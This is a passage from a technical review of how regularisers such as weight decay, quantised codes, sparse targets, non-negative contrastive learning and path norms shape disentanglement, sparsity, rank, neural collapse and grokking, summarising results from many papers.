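Locatello and colleagues also tested how well such penalties work in practice. They compared the β-VAE with five related methods, including some that directly penalise dependence or covariance between code dimensions. They trained each method on seven image datasets with known factors, using six penalty strengths and 50 random seeds for each strength, which gave more than 12,000 models in total. All models used the same network architecture and optimiser.

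No method was consistently best. On average, the choice of method explained 37% of the variance in disentanglement scores, and adding the penalty strength raised this to 59%. The other 41% came from the random seed, which determines things like the starting weights. A run with a poor penalty strength could score higher than a run with a good one if it had a luckier seed.

A user without labels would also struggle to find the good runs. Quantities that can be computed without labels, such as reconstruction error and the size of the KL penalty, did not reliably predict disentanglement. Good settings also transferred poorly. When Locatello and colleagues chose a setting by its score and tried it with a new seed, it matched or beat a random choice 80.7% of the time on the same dataset and measure. When both the dataset and the measure could change, this fell to 54.9%.

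Stronger penalties generally made the dimensions of the noisy codes less correlated, as intended. But researchers usually discard the noise and use the means as the representation, and correlations among the means generally rose. The exception was a method that penalised the covariance of the means directly.

More disentangled codes did not reliably let a classifier learn the factors from fewer examples. Locatello and colleagues did not test whether people found the codes easier to interpret. Their scores also depend on how disentanglement is defined. A longer version of the study, *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), reports that a code can count as disentangled by one measure but not by another.

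### Quantised codes and strong weight decay

One response to the theorem is to add assumptions that fit the data. *Disentanglement via Latent Quantization* (Hsu, Dorrell and colleagues, 2023) assumes that images come from a tidy set of factors and that the mapping from factors to images is fairly simple. Its autoencoder rounds each code dimension to the nearest of ten learned values and is trained with unusually strong weight decay on both the encoder and the decoder.

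Rounding makes some mixtures of factors impossible. If two code dimensions each take ten evenly spaced values, their combinations form a square grid. Rotating this grid by 45° spreads its points over 19 values per axis, but the code allows only ten. Rounding alone does not prevent a scrambled code, because a flexible network could assign the 100 combinations of two ten-valued factors to the 100 grid points in any order. Hsu and colleagues conjecture that weight decay favours an orderly assignment because the decoder can then use each value consistently, which should take a simpler function.

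They tested this on four image datasets with six to nine known factors. Their modularity score is the average share of each code dimension's information that concerns its main factor, rescaled so that an even split between factors gives 0 and complete specialisation gives 1. Averaged over the datasets, the score was 0.40 for a plain autoencoder, 0.59 for the β-VAE, 0.54 for the energy-penalised autoencoder of Whittington and colleagues, and 0.76 for the quantised autoencoder. The quantised model scored 0.95 on Shapes3D, the easiest dataset, and 0.61 on images of a real robot arm.

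Quantisation and weight decay both seem to matter. The plain autoencoder scored only 0.40, even though Hsu and colleagues tuned its weight decay too. Removing weight decay from the quantised model lowered its score on one dataset, Falcor3D, from 0.71 to 0.65.

A second score measures how well a linear model can predict the factors from all the code dimensions together, whether or not each factor aligns with a single dimension. The plain autoencoder averaged 0.81 and the quantised one 0.84. Most of the information a linear model could use was therefore already in the plain autoencoder's code, and the new constraints mainly moved it onto separate dimensions. This again fits the weakest version of the claim about regularisers.

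The test suited the method in one respect, because the datasets' factors, like the quantised code, take a limited number of values. Hsu and colleagues raise this concern and say they do not fully understand why the method works so well. They also chose the best-performing weight decay separately for each dataset. Locatello and colleagues had warned against making such choices with disentanglement scores, because computing them requires labels that a user of a new dataset would not have.

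### Preventing collapse without choosing axes

Many image networks now learn without labels or a decoder. In self-supervised learning, the network receives two altered views of the same photograph, such as two crops, and learns to give them similar vectors. It could do this perfectly by giving every image the same vector, a failure called collapse. Here the regulariser is needed for the network to learn anything useful.

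VICReg (Bardes, Ponce and LeCun, 2022) prevents collapse with two penalties. One keeps the variance of each dimension from shrinking to zero. The other pushes the covariance between each pair of dimensions towards zero, so that the dimensions don't all carry the same information. In *Rectified LpJEPA*, Kuang, Dagade and colleagues (2026) point out that such penalties don't constrain more complex dependence between dimensions.

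Penalties on variance and covariance leave the axes of a representation arbitrary. If the dimensions have equal variances and zero covariances, rotating the vectors changes neither those values nor the distance between two views of the same input. For example, two independent factors with the same uniform distribution fill a square. Rotating the square by 45° produces a diamond with the same covariance, but each axis now mixes both factors.

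*LeJEPA* (2025), by Balestriero and LeCun, constrains the whole distribution. Its penalty, SIGReg, projects the vectors onto many random directions and compares each projection with a Gaussian. If the projection in every direction matches, the full distribution must be an isotropic Gaussian, which Balestriero and LeCun argue is the best distribution for a general-purpose representation.

This target removes information about the axes that a covariance penalty can leave in place. With the diamond, a researcher could inspect the shape of the cloud after training and rotate the axes back to match the original square. A perfectly round Gaussian has no corners or edges to guide the rotation. It may still contain meaningful directions, but finding them would require labels or other information.

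Das and Chaudhari (2026) report in *LeJEPA Features Are Not Isotropic, and Should Not Be* that LeJEPA networks do not reach this target in practice. In a round Gaussian, a vector's length is independent of its direction, but they argue that the term that draws two views together makes length and direction dependent. A version that controls length and direction separately, without requiring independence, reached the same accuracy on the ImageNet-1k image collection in 4.7 times fewer epochs (passes through the data) and improved the final accuracy by 1.8 points. The uneven shape of LeJEPA's cloud might reveal special directions, but SIGReg does not favour aligning them with neurons, because its random projections treat all directions alike whether or not the network reaches the target.

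### Non-negative contrastive learning

Contrastive learning prevents collapse by also pushing the vectors of different images apart. One version of the loss is

loss = −2 · average of f(x)·f(x⁺) + average of (f(x)·f(x⁻))²

where f(x) is the vector for one view, x⁺ is another view of the same image and x⁻ is a view drawn at random from the data. The loss depends only on dot products, which rotation preserves. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Non-negative Contrastive Learning*, removed this freedom by applying a ReLU to the output.

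The ReLU makes every vector non-negative, so two vectors have a dot product of zero only if they share no active neurons. The loss therefore pushes unrelated images towards separate sets of neurons. Without the ReLU, two vectors could both use every neuron and still have a dot product of zero, because positive and negative products cancel. The ReLU also restricts rotation. If a cat image has the vector (1, 0) and a car image has (0, 1), rotating both by 45° would keep their dot products but make one of the numbers negative. Swapping the two neurons is the only change that keeps all the dot products and leaves every number non-negative.

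Wang and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, the best code is unique apart from the order of its neurons. In this code, each active neuron's value is proportional to the probability that the image belongs to one hidden class. The theorem assumes that two views of an image are independent draws from the same class. It also assumes that every class has at least one image that belongs to it alone, and these images determine the code's axes.

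The hidden classes need not be concepts that people use. Two crops of one photograph have far more in common than two random pictures of dogs, so treating the crops as independent draws from a class requires much finer classes than "dog". Wang and colleagues allow the extreme case in which every original image is its own class. With enough neurons, the best code would then have one neuron for each photograph. The theorem guarantees aligned features, but whether they are meaningful depends on how the training views group the images.

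In experiments, about 90% of the entries in each vector were zero, compared with almost none for ordinary contrastive learning. The images that most strongly activated a neuron looked more alike, and a larger share of all the images that activated it belonged to a single class. Sparsity itself partly explains this larger share. With ten equally common classes, the share is only 10% for a neuron that is active on every image, even if its strongest activations all come from one class.

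Another measure was the information that a neuron carries about the input beyond what all the other neurons carry. On ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, this score rose from 0.69 to 3.87 hundredths for the 100 top-ranked neurons, but only from 0.47 to 0.48 hundredths over all the neurons, so the improvement seems to be concentrated in a minority of them. Wang and colleagues attribute the smaller gain to noisy dimensions. Keeping only the quarter of the neurons with the highest average activation gave the same classification accuracy as keeping all of them, 68.9%, while a random quarter gave 64.3%.

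### Sparse target distributions

Kuang and colleagues combined the ReLU with LeJEPA's approach of matching a distribution. To sample from their target distribution, they draw independent values from a bell-shaped distribution centred on μ and set the negative ones to zero. Lowering μ makes the target sparser. With μ = 0, half the entries should be active. If the sharply peaked Laplace distribution is used instead, μ = −3 should leave about 0.7% active. The training loss compares random projections of the network's vectors with the same projections of samples from the target.

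The table gives results on ImageNet-100. Kuang and colleagues measured accuracy by training one linear classifier on the vectors that the penalty acts on and another on the output of the main network, a few layers earlier.

| Method | Active entries | Accuracy, regularised vectors | Accuracy, earlier layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| VICReg | 100% | 78.9% | 84.2% |
| VICReg with a ReLU | 71.2% | 77.7% | 84.5% |
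| LeJEPA | 100% | 79.5% | 84.8% |
| Non-negative contrastive | 0.9% | 76.9% | 82.6% |
| Sparse Laplace target, μ = 0 | 69.4% | 80.4% | 84.7% |
| Sparse Laplace target, μ = −3 | 1.0% | 71.9% | 82.7% |

Across a range of targets, moderate sparsity barely reduced accuracy, which declined slowly until about 95% of the entries were zero and then dropped sharply. With about 1% of entries active, non-negative contrastive learning had five points higher accuracy when measured on the sparse vectors themselves. Kuang and colleagues report that sparsity generally followed their formula closely, but in this test the target of 50% active entries produced 69.4%.

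A sparse target, like a ReLU alone, does not necessarily determine which features lie along the neuron directions. Suppose the values before the ReLU follow a round Gaussian distribution centred on zero. Rotating them leaves this distribution unchanged, so the ReLU's output still matches the target, but each neuron now responds to a different mixture of features. The distribution penalty is the same before and after the rotation, and only the term that compares two views could change. In non-negative contrastive learning, however, rotating the values before the ReLU generally changes the dot products between images, and therefore the loss.

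Kuang and colleagues illustrate their features with attribution maps, which mark the parts of an image that affect the output, but their main tests measure accuracy, sparsity and statistical independence, not interpretability. Pairs of neurons were closer to independent with their method than with VICReg. This is weak evidence that the features are meaningful, because in the Gaussian example the neurons remain fully independent after a rotation mixes their features.

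## How weight decay removes neurons and lowers rank

An L2 penalty shrinks a single weight without taking it to zero, and it does not favour any axes in a linear layer. But in a ReLU network it can favour removing whole neurons, because a neuron's effect depends on the product of its incoming and outgoing weights.

### The L1 penalty inside weight decay

A ReLU neuron with incoming weights w, bias b and outgoing weights v adds v · ReLU(w·x − b) to the next layer. Multiplying w and b by a positive number γ and dividing v by γ leaves this contribution unchanged, but it changes the penalty. Parhi and Nowak (2023), in *Deep Learning Meets Sparse Regularization*, work out the lowest penalty when the bias is exempt. Half the sum of the squared weights is

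½ (γ²‖w‖² + ‖v‖²/γ²)

where ‖w‖ is the norm of w, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. This is smallest when γ² = ‖v‖/‖w‖. The two norms are then equal, and the penalty is their product, ‖w‖‖v‖.

If a neuron's incoming and outgoing weights have norms 8 and 2, for example, the penalty is half the sum of their squares, (64 + 4)/2 = 34. Halving the incoming weights and doubling the outgoing ones makes both norms 4 and lowers the penalty to 16, or 8 × 2, which is the lowest possible by rescaling. At a minimum of the total loss, each neuron's incoming and outgoing norms must therefore be equal. This is called the neural balance theorem, and it holds for ReLU and other activation functions whose output scales with their input, but not for the sigmoid.

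For a network with one hidden layer, minimising

data loss + λ · ½ Σₖ (‖wₖ‖² + ‖vₖ‖²)

thus gives the same solutions, apart from rescaling, as minimising

data loss + λ Σₖ ‖wₖ‖‖vₖ‖

where k runs over the neurons. If we rescale each neuron so that ‖wₖ‖ = 1, the second penalty becomes the sum of the norms ‖vₖ‖. Statisticians call this a group lasso. It works like an L1 penalty on groups of weights, so it can set all of a neuron's outgoing weights to zero together.

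In the simplest case, a neuron has one incoming weight and one outgoing weight, and its strength is their product. Suppose the data loss and λ are the same as in the table in the first section, with this strength in place of the single weight. If the penalty is λ times half the sum of the squares of the two weights, its lowest value for a given strength is 0.2 times that strength. A neuron of strength 0.1 therefore disappears and one of strength 2 falls to 1.8, just as under L1.

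In deeper networks, a weight between two hidden layers is outgoing for one neuron and incoming for another, but the penalty still contains a product of norms for every neuron. Parhi and Nowak trace an early version of the result to 1998 and say it became well known only after it was rediscovered in 2015.

### Sparse solutions are not the only solutions

The equivalence guarantees that at least one network with the lowest total loss has no more active neurons than there are data points. Other networks with the same loss may have more, because splitting a neuron into identical weaker ones leaves the penalty unchanged, as with the half-strength copies in the first section.

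Splitting a function among neurons that are not identical can also leave the penalty unchanged. The graph of a ReLU network with one input and one output is made of straight pieces. Each neuron adds a kink, and the neuron's strength is the size of the change in slope there, so weight decay penalises the total change in slope. Suppose the graph has to pass through the points (−1, 0), (0, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 3). The slope must rise from 0 to 2. One neuron can do this with a kink at 0.5, or two neurons can each add 1 to the slope, at 0 and at 1. Many neurons could also approximate the curve x² between 0 and 1. The penalty is 2 in every case.

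Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) report in *PathProx* that gradient descent with weight decay seldom finds a sparse solution, even where one exists. Decay alone never makes a weight exactly zero. Their algorithm minimises the product of norms instead. After each gradient step, it shortens every neuron's vector of outgoing weights by a fixed amount, and removes the neuron if the vector is shorter than that amount. It reached sparse solutions much faster than ordinary training.

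### Penalising biases and using powers below 1

Including the biases in the penalty can rule out many of the solutions with extra kinks. Boursier and Flammarion (2023) showed in *Penalising the biases in norm regularisation enforces sparsity* that, for networks with one input, this multiplies the penalty on a kink at position x by √(1 + x²). Because this factor curves upwards, a single kink is penalised less than the same change in slope spread over several kinks around it.

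The other option is an ℓp path norm, which raises each neuron's strength to a power p between 0 and 1 before adding the results. Splitting a neuron into two equal copies then multiplies its penalty by 2^(1−p), or about 1.41 when p is 0.5. The table compares the penalties for the four points above.

| Solution | Weights only | Weights and biases | ℓp path norm, p = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One kink at 0.5 | 2 | 2.24 | 1.41 |
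| Kinks at 0 and 1 | 2 | 2.41 | 2 |
| Many small kinks along x² | 2 | about 2.30 | grows with the number of kinks |

Boursier and Flammarion proved that penalising the biases leaves a single best function if the network can also add a straight line without penalty. This function has the fewest possible kinks unless six or more consecutive data points bend in the same direction. In an experiment with 200 hidden neurons, penalising the biases produced a function with two kinks, the minimum for the data. When the biases were not penalised, the kinks were scattered and part of the function was almost smooth.

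However, a function with two kinks can come from a network with more than two neurons. Boursier and Flammarion point out that many neurons can remain active while aligning in a few directions. Two neurons with kinks in the same place can jointly produce a single kink without increasing the penalty, so this remedy simplifies the function without necessarily removing neurons. The proof also covers only networks with a single input.

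The ℓp path norm does penalise duplicates. *Global Minimizers of ℓ^p-Regularized Objectives Yield the Sparsest ReLU Neural Networks* (Nakhleh and Nowak, 2025) proved that, with one input and N data points, the best network never needs more than N − 2 neurons for any p between 0 and 1. With any number of inputs, every best network has the fewest possible non-zero incoming weights and biases when p is below a threshold that depends on the data. Nobody knows an efficient way to calculate this threshold. The theorems cover networks with one hidden layer and describe the best solution, which gradient descent may not find.

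### What the sparsest network represents

Nakhleh and Nowak tested the penalty on six points that rise from 0 to 1, stay at 1 and fall back to 0. The sparsest network that fits them has three neurons. They trained networks with 80 hidden neurons for 100,000 passes through the data, using plain Adam, AdamW or path norms with p at 0.4, 0.7 and 1. Only the run with p at 0.4 reached the three-neuron solution. The runs with p at 0.7 and 1 each kept one small extra neuron, while Adam and AdamW left far more neurons active.

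With one input, however, the p = 1 path norm is the same penalty that weight decay implicitly applies. Most of the sparsity gap between AdamW and the path norms therefore can't come from using a power below 1. The path-norm runs used a thresholding step that sets small weights to exactly zero, which AdamW lacks. AdamW also applies its decay outside the gradient, so it doesn't minimise the L2 objective. In a second test, with ten random data points and 50 inputs, all three path norms again gave much sparser networks than Adam or AdamW, and p = 0.4 gave the sparsest.

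The three-neuron solution also shows that a sparser network can be harder to explain in terms of the data. Joining the six points with straight lines takes four neurons, with kinks at −1, 0, 1 and 2. Each kink marks something a person can name, such as the start of the plateau. The sparsest network, with three neurons, replaces the two kinks at the ends of the plateau with one at 0.5, where there is no data point. Its function rises to a peak of 1.5 and has no plateau. Both networks fit the data perfectly and have the same weight-decay penalty of 4.

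Larger networks could face a similar trade-off. If a penalty removes neurons without reducing the number of features the task requires, the remaining neurons each have to represent more features.

### Fewer directions

The rank of a weight matrix is the number of independent directions in its output. A layer with 1,000 neurons and a weight matrix of rank 3 can pass on only three independent quantities from its input, before any bias or ReLU. In a linear network, weight decay favours removing directions instead of neurons, because it acts as an L1 penalty on the map's singular values, which are its strengths along a set of perpendicular directions. The lowest penalty for a two-layer linear map is the sum of these values.

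Galanti, Gupte and colleagues (2022), in *Characterizing the Implicit Bias of Regularized SGD in Rank Minimization*, found another route to low rank that applies to many kinds of network. It depends on mini-batch stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which updates the weights after each small random batch of examples. The argument for a fully connected layer has three steps:

1. The gradient from one example is a matrix of rank 1, so the gradient from a batch of B examples has rank at most B.
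2. Each update multiplies the old weights by 1 − 2μλ, where μ is the learning rate and λ the strength of the L2 penalty, and then adds a new gradient term.
3. After n updates, the original weights have shrunk by a factor of (1 − 2μλ)ⁿ. Everything else in the matrix comes from the last n batches and has rank at most nB.

Weight decay thus makes the network gradually forget its older updates. Once the overall size of the weights has settled, the matrix is within a relative error ε of one whose rank is at most

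B · ln(2/ε) / (2μλ)

This limit does not depend on the width of the layer, but it is loose. Galanti and colleagues trained a network 10,000 neurons wide with batch size B = 6, μ = 0.1 and λ = 0.008. With an allowed error of 30%, the formula limits the rank to about 7,100. With B = 128 and λ = 0.0005, the limit would be about 2.4 million, which is more than the layer's width and so would not constrain the rank.

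The experiments support the predicted trends better than they support the size of the bound. Galanti and colleagues trained ResNet-18, an image classifier, on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They estimated rank by counting the singular values larger than a thousandth of the largest one. Smaller batches, higher learning rates and stronger weight decay all lowered the average rank. Without weight decay, batch size made little difference. The trends also appeared in other architectures, including a small vision transformer. Lower rank had only a marginal effect on accuracy on new images.

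The theory's scope is still disputed. Galanti and colleagues call their setting much more realistic than those of earlier work, but the survey *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) lists their result among those established in idealised settings.

Low rank is weak evidence of meaningful features. *Low-rank bias, weight decay, and model merging in neural networks* (2025) reports that stronger weight decay lowered a smoother measure of rank even in networks that made many classification mistakes. A network can therefore have low rank without learning its task well. Rotation also leaves rank unchanged, so lowering rank does not align features with neurons. If a layer represents more features than its rank, the features must overlap.

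### Filters that disappear in image networks

Weight decay sometimes switches off whole units in practice. Mehta, Kim and Theobalt, in *On Implicit Filter Level Sparsity in Convolutional Neural Networks*, studied this in filters, which are units that respond to the same pattern at every position in an image. Their main network had seven convolutional layers with ReLUs and batch normalisation, which standardises each filter's output and multiplies it by a learned scale. They counted a filter as inactive if its scale fell below 0.001. Removing the inactive filters did not change the test error.

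The table shows results for CIFAR-10 and for CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. Every penalty has the same nominal strength, 0.0001.

| Training | Inactive, CIFAR-10 | Error, CIFAR-10 | Inactive, CIFAR-100 | Error, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGD with L2 | 0% | 11.8% | 0% | 37.4% |
| Adam, no penalty | 0% | 11.0% | 0% | 40.3% |
| Adam with L2 in the loss | 70% | 10.5% | 47% | 36.6% |
| Adam with separate weight decay | 40% | 11.2% | 3% | 36.2% |

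The group-lasso equivalence alone does not explain this pattern, because it would also apply to SGD. The network trained with SGD did lose 27% of its filters on CIFAR-10 when the penalty was ten times stronger, but its error rose to 21.8%.

Mehta and colleagues propose that the filters disappear because the penalty shrinks their weights at every step, even when the data loss gives them no gradient. A ReLU passes no gradient when it is inactive, so a filter that is active on few images receives few updates from the data. Adam makes this worse. It tends to learn filters that are active on fewer images, for reasons that remain unclear, and it shrinks weights with small gradients especially fast when the L2 penalty is part of the loss.

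Other experiments fit this account. Fewer filters became inactive with larger batches, which are more likely to contain an image that activates a given filter. Harder tasks also left fewer filters inactive. Training the network on computer-generated pictures of 30 kinds of object made 70% of its filters inactive when the backgrounds were plain and 57% when they were cluttered. When it was trained on ImageNet, almost none became inactive. VGG-16, a larger network, lost about 7% of its filters on ImageNet.

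For interpretability, which filters weight decay removes matters more than how many. Filters that are active on few inputs are the most vulnerable, so a detector for a rare but easily named object would be at greater risk than one that responds to a texture found in nearly every photograph. Penalties on activity, by contrast, favour features that are absent from most inputs. The experiments by Mehta and colleagues show that weight decay and activity penalties can have opposite effects on rarely active features. Mehta and colleagues did not examine what the lost filters responded to, so the experiments don't show that meaningful ones disappeared.

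### Neural collapse

Weight decay also affects the arrangement of the last hidden layer in a classifier. Researchers often continue training after the network has classified every training example correctly. *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training* (2020) documented four changes during this phase, known together as neural collapse:

- The vectors for training examples of the same class converge on their class mean.
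- The class means, measured from their overall average, become equal in length and equally far apart in angle.
- The weights that the output layer uses for each class line up with that class's mean.
- The network assigns each input to the class with the nearest mean.

The second change produces a shape called a simplex. With C classes, the cosine of the angle between any two means is −1/(C − 1), the widest separation possible when all the angles are equal. Three classes form a triangle with angles of 120° between the means, and four form a tetrahedron. The simplex has C − 1 dimensions, so a 512-neuron layer that separates ten classes would end up using nine directions. This differs from the collapse in self-supervised learning, where every image gets the same vector.

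*Wide Neural Networks Trained with Weight Decay Provably Exhibit Neural Collapse* (Jacot, Súkeník and colleagues, 2024) proves that gradient descent with weight decay leads to neural collapse in networks that have a wide first layer and end in at least two linear layers. The full result also requires a solution that is nearly optimal or stable at large learning rates.

The form of weight decay also affects whether neural collapse occurs. In *Optimizer choice matters for the emergence of Neural Collapse*, Zhao, Cheng and colleagues (2026) trained image classifiers about 3,900 times with different optimisers and settings. Adam with an L2 penalty in the loss often produced collapse, but AdamW did not. Stronger weight decay generally produced stronger collapse, and networks trained without it showed no clear collapse within a practical training time. The researchers do not rule out collapse after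 unlimited training, which others have proved occurs in a simplified model without weight decay.

Their explanation concerns the sum of the output layer's weight vectors over all classes, which must approach zero in full collapse. The gradients of the usual classification loss add up to zero over the classes, so under SGD only weight decay changes this sum, shrinking it exponentially. Adam rescales each gradient separately, so the gradients no longer cancel. For example, the gradients 0.6, −0.5 and −0.1 add up to zero, but their signs add up to −1. Zhao and colleagues proved that, in a simplified model of AdamW that uses only the signs, weight decay applied separately from the gradient cannot bring the sum to zero. If the penalty is instead part of the gradient, the sum first grows and then vanishes as the learning rate falls.

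However, a network can lose most of the variation within each class without reaching full collapse. In one set of runs on Fashion-MNIST, a collection of clothing images, the measure of within-class variation fell by 99.5% under Adam and 97.2% under AdamW. The arrangement of the classes differed more between the two optimisers, with its distance from a simplex falling by 64% under Adam but only 32% under AdamW.

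*Trojan Cleansing with Neural Collapse* (2024) notes that collapse is a matter of degree and says the original experiments showed that this phase of training improves interpretability. The collapsed layer is easy to describe because it has one point per class and a rule that picks the nearest. But the people who labelled the data chose those classes in advance. If they labelled photographs only as "animal" or "vehicle", full collapse would leave a single direction in the last hidden layer. All the training photographs of dogs and cats would have the same vector there, so even a sparse autoencoder could not recover the difference between them from that layer.

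Collapse also does not give each class its own neuron. The definition fixes the angles between the class means but not their orientation, so a rotated simplex in which every neuron responds to several classes satisfies it equally well.

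## Weight decay and the features that appear after memorisation

Weight decay can remove neurons and lower rank, and it may also determine whether a network learns meaningful features. The clearest evidence comes from grokking, in which a network fits its training data early but becomes accurate on unseen data only much later. Alethea Power and colleagues named the effect in 2022 after observing it on small arithmetic tasks. These tasks are the most direct test of whether networks need a regulariser to learn such features, because researchers know which features solve them and can train the same network with and without decay.

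### Modular addition and Fourier features

Modular addition works like adding hours on a clock. If the modulus M is 12, then 9 + 5 = 2. The network usually receives each number as a list of M entries, with a 1 in that number's position and zeros elsewhere, so nothing in the input shows that 5 comes after 4. Researchers train the network on some of the M² pairs of numbers and test it on the rest, where memorised answers don't help.

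Fourier features solve the task by turning numbers into angles. A feature of frequency k places the number a at an angle of 360° × ka/M on a circle. With M = 12 and k = 1, 9 is at 270° and 5 is at 150°. The angles add up to 420°, which is the same as 60°, the position of 2. With k = 5, the angles are 270° and 30°, and their sum of 300° is again the position of 2. A network can represent an angle by its cosine and sine, and it can add two angles with identities such as

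cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

With M = 113, neighbouring positions on the circle are only about 3° apart, so a single frequency barely separates the right answer from the closest wrong ones. If the network scores each answer by the cosine of its distance from the correct angle, the right answer scores 1 and the closest wrong answer scores 0.998. The closest wrong answers differ from one frequency to another, so adding the scores from several frequencies gives the right answer a clearly higher total than the others.

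In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) discovered this method by reverse-engineering small transformers, the type of network used for language models. They checked their explanation by removing Fourier components from the networks. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reports that these transformers used three to eight frequencies.

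Nanda and colleagues divided training into memorisation, circuit formation and cleanup. The Fourier circuit grows gradually while the network still gives wrong answers to unseen pairs, and the memorising components disappear later. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) places the jump in accuracy during cleanup, when the memorising components no longer override the Fourier circuit's output.

These features are meaningful in that someone who knows the trigonometry can say what each one stands for and how the network uses it, but they would be hard to recognise from examples alone. With M = 113, a neuron that follows the cosine of one input number at frequency 5 is most active when that number is 0, 23, 45, 68 or 90. A reader who missed the even spacing might call this neuron polysemantic.

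### The gradient that remains after memorisation

Tian (2025), in *Provable Scaling Laws of Feature Emergence from Learning Dynamics of Grokking*, explains how weight decay can produce these features. The theory covers networks with one hidden layer, trained on squared error, and divides their training into three stages:

1. **Lazy learning.** The hidden layer stays close to its random starting weights, while the output layer learns to fit the training pairs using these random features.
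2. **Independent feature learning.** Each hidden neuron learns a feature without being affected by the other neurons.
3. **Interactive feature learning.** The gradient pushes neurons with similar activations apart and concentrates on the features that are still missing.

The hidden layer learns from the gradient that comes back through the output layer. This gradient is the remaining error multiplied by the output weights. If the output layer fits the training data perfectly, the error is zero and so is the gradient. Weight decay prevents a perfect fit by keeping the output weights slightly too small.

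Suppose that a single hidden neuron has an activation of 1, its output weight is v, and the target output is 1. With weight decay λ, minimising ½(1 − v)² + ½λv² gives v = 1/(1 + λ) and leaves an error of λ/(1 + λ). The gradient on the neuron's activation is the product of this error and the output weight, λ/(1 + λ)². This is 0.0098 when λ is 0.01, about 0.001 when λ is 0.001, and zero without decay. For small λ, the gradient is roughly proportional to λ, so weight decay in effect acts as the learning rate for the hidden features.

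For a whole hidden layer, Tian shows that the gradient after memorisation is approximately proportional to

λ ỸỸᵀF̃

where F̃ holds the neurons' activations on each training pair and Ỹ holds the correct answers, both with their averages subtracted. The product ỸỸᵀ connects pairs that have the same answer. If a neuron responds more than average to pairs that add up to 7, such as 2 + 5, the gradient raises its activation on 3 + 4 as well. Random starting weights give each neuron some accidental preferences of this kind, and the gradient strengthens them.

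### Why each neuron settles on one frequency

Following this gradient is the same as climbing an energy function

E(w) = ½ ‖Ỹᵀσ(Xw)‖²

where w is the neuron's incoming weights, X the inputs and σ the activation function. To calculate the energy, one adds up the neuron's activations over all the training pairs with a given answer, measured relative to its average activation. One then squares this total, repeats the process for every answer, and halves the sum. The energy is high if the neuron's activation depends strongly on the answer. Tian keeps the length of w fixed to reflect weight decay, since the energy could otherwise grow without limit.

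The detailed analysis uses the activation function σ(x) = x² and all M² pairs. Among the pairs with a given answer, each number appears exactly once in each position, so a linear neuron would have the same average activation for every answer and therefore no energy. Squaring adds a term that multiplies the contributions of the two numbers. Averaged over the pairs with a given answer, this product is a cosine of the answer if both contributions are cosines of the same frequency, and zero if their frequencies differ.

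A neuron could still mix frequencies by using the same two frequencies for both numbers. If one frequency has a share s of the neuron's squared weights and the other has the rest, the neuron's energy is proportional to s² + (1 − s)². An even split gives 0.5, an 80–20 split gives 0.68 and a single frequency gives 1. Climbing the energy function therefore pushes the neuron towards one frequency. Tian proved that when M is odd, every peak of the function is a single frequency.

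Weight decay leaves some error for the hidden layer to learn from, while the activation function and the structure of addition determine which features the layer learns. The L2 penalty does not determine their frequencies, just as it does not favour any axes in a linear layer.

Fourier features also need far fewer neurons than memorisation. Under conditions that include complex-valued weights, 2M − 2 neurons are enough to produce every answer, compared with M² if each neuron memorises one pair. With M = 71, this is 140 neurons instead of 5,041.

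The features also depend on the training data. Tian proved that a random sample of roughly M log M pairs is enough to preserve the Fourier peaks, but too few or badly chosen pairs can create peaks that correspond to memorisation. In an experiment with M = 127 and 20% of the pairs, the Adam optimiser found Fourier features with learning rates of 0.001 and 0.002, but with a rate of 0.005 it found higher-energy solutions that failed on unseen pairs. A network can therefore move beyond its random features and still learn features that only memorise the training pairs.

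### Training with and without decay

Tian tested the role of weight decay by training networks with 2,048 hidden neurons on 40% of the pairs for M = 71, averaging the results over 15 random seeds. The networks grokked with a decay of 0.0002 but not without decay. With decay, the output weights changed first and the hidden weights later. At around 100 passes through the data, the gradient reaching the hidden layer was larger with decay than without it.

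This is stronger evidence that regularisation shapes features than the experiments in which constraints moved existing features onto separate neurons, because weight decay changed what the network could compute.

However, the theory shows that a useful signal can reach the hidden layer without decay. Early in training, the output layer has not yet fitted the data, so the error is large. If the output weights start small, the gradient soon contains the same term, ỸỸᵀF̃, that decay produces later. This early signal grows, then fades as the fit improves, falling to zero without decay or to a small positive level with it. The hidden layer may learn useful features before the signal fades if it changes quickly enough.

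Tian uses this early signal to explain why some networks grok without decay. In 2023, Andrey Gromov reported grokking without regularisation, and Tian attributes this to a high initial learning rate. Small starting weights have a similar effect because they add less noise to the signal. In Tian's experiments, setting the output weights to zero at the start sped up feature learning, by up to ten times in deeper networks. Tian concludes that decay can be sufficient for feature learning but is not necessary.

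### How leftover error strengthens weak features

Pracher, de Jong and colleagues (2026), in *A Spectral Theory of Grokking*, also trace feature learning to the error that weight decay leaves behind and show where in the network's outputs this error is largest. Their theory covers homogeneous networks, in which multiplying every weight by c multiplies the output by c^D. A ReLU network without biases is homogeneous, with D equal to its number of weight layers.

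The outputs over the whole training set can be broken down into patterns. Each pattern has a strength Λ, which measures how much a small training step can change the outputs along that pattern. These strengths are eigenvalues of the neural tangent kernel, a matrix that records how much a training step on one example changes the outputs on the others. If the kernel stays fixed, training with squared error and an L2 penalty leaves this fraction of each target pattern unlearned:

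residual fraction = Dλ / (Λ + Dλ)

Here λ is the penalty strength, adjusted for the scale of the loss. The table gives the fraction for a network with D = 2.

| Strength of pattern (Λ) | λ = 0 | λ = 0.001 | λ = 0.01 | λ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0.2% | 2% | 17% |
| 0.1 | 0% | 2% | 17% | 67% |
| 0.01 | 0% | 17% | 67% | 95% |

With λ = 0.01, the network leaves 2% of a pattern unlearned if its current features represent that pattern well, and 67% if they represent it weakly. It can still get every training example right, because accuracy only requires the correct answer to have the highest score.

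In a real network the kernel can change, and the leftover error can strengthen the weak patterns. Pracher and colleagues describe this with the simplified equation

rate of change of Λ = a × (remaining error) − 2λΛ

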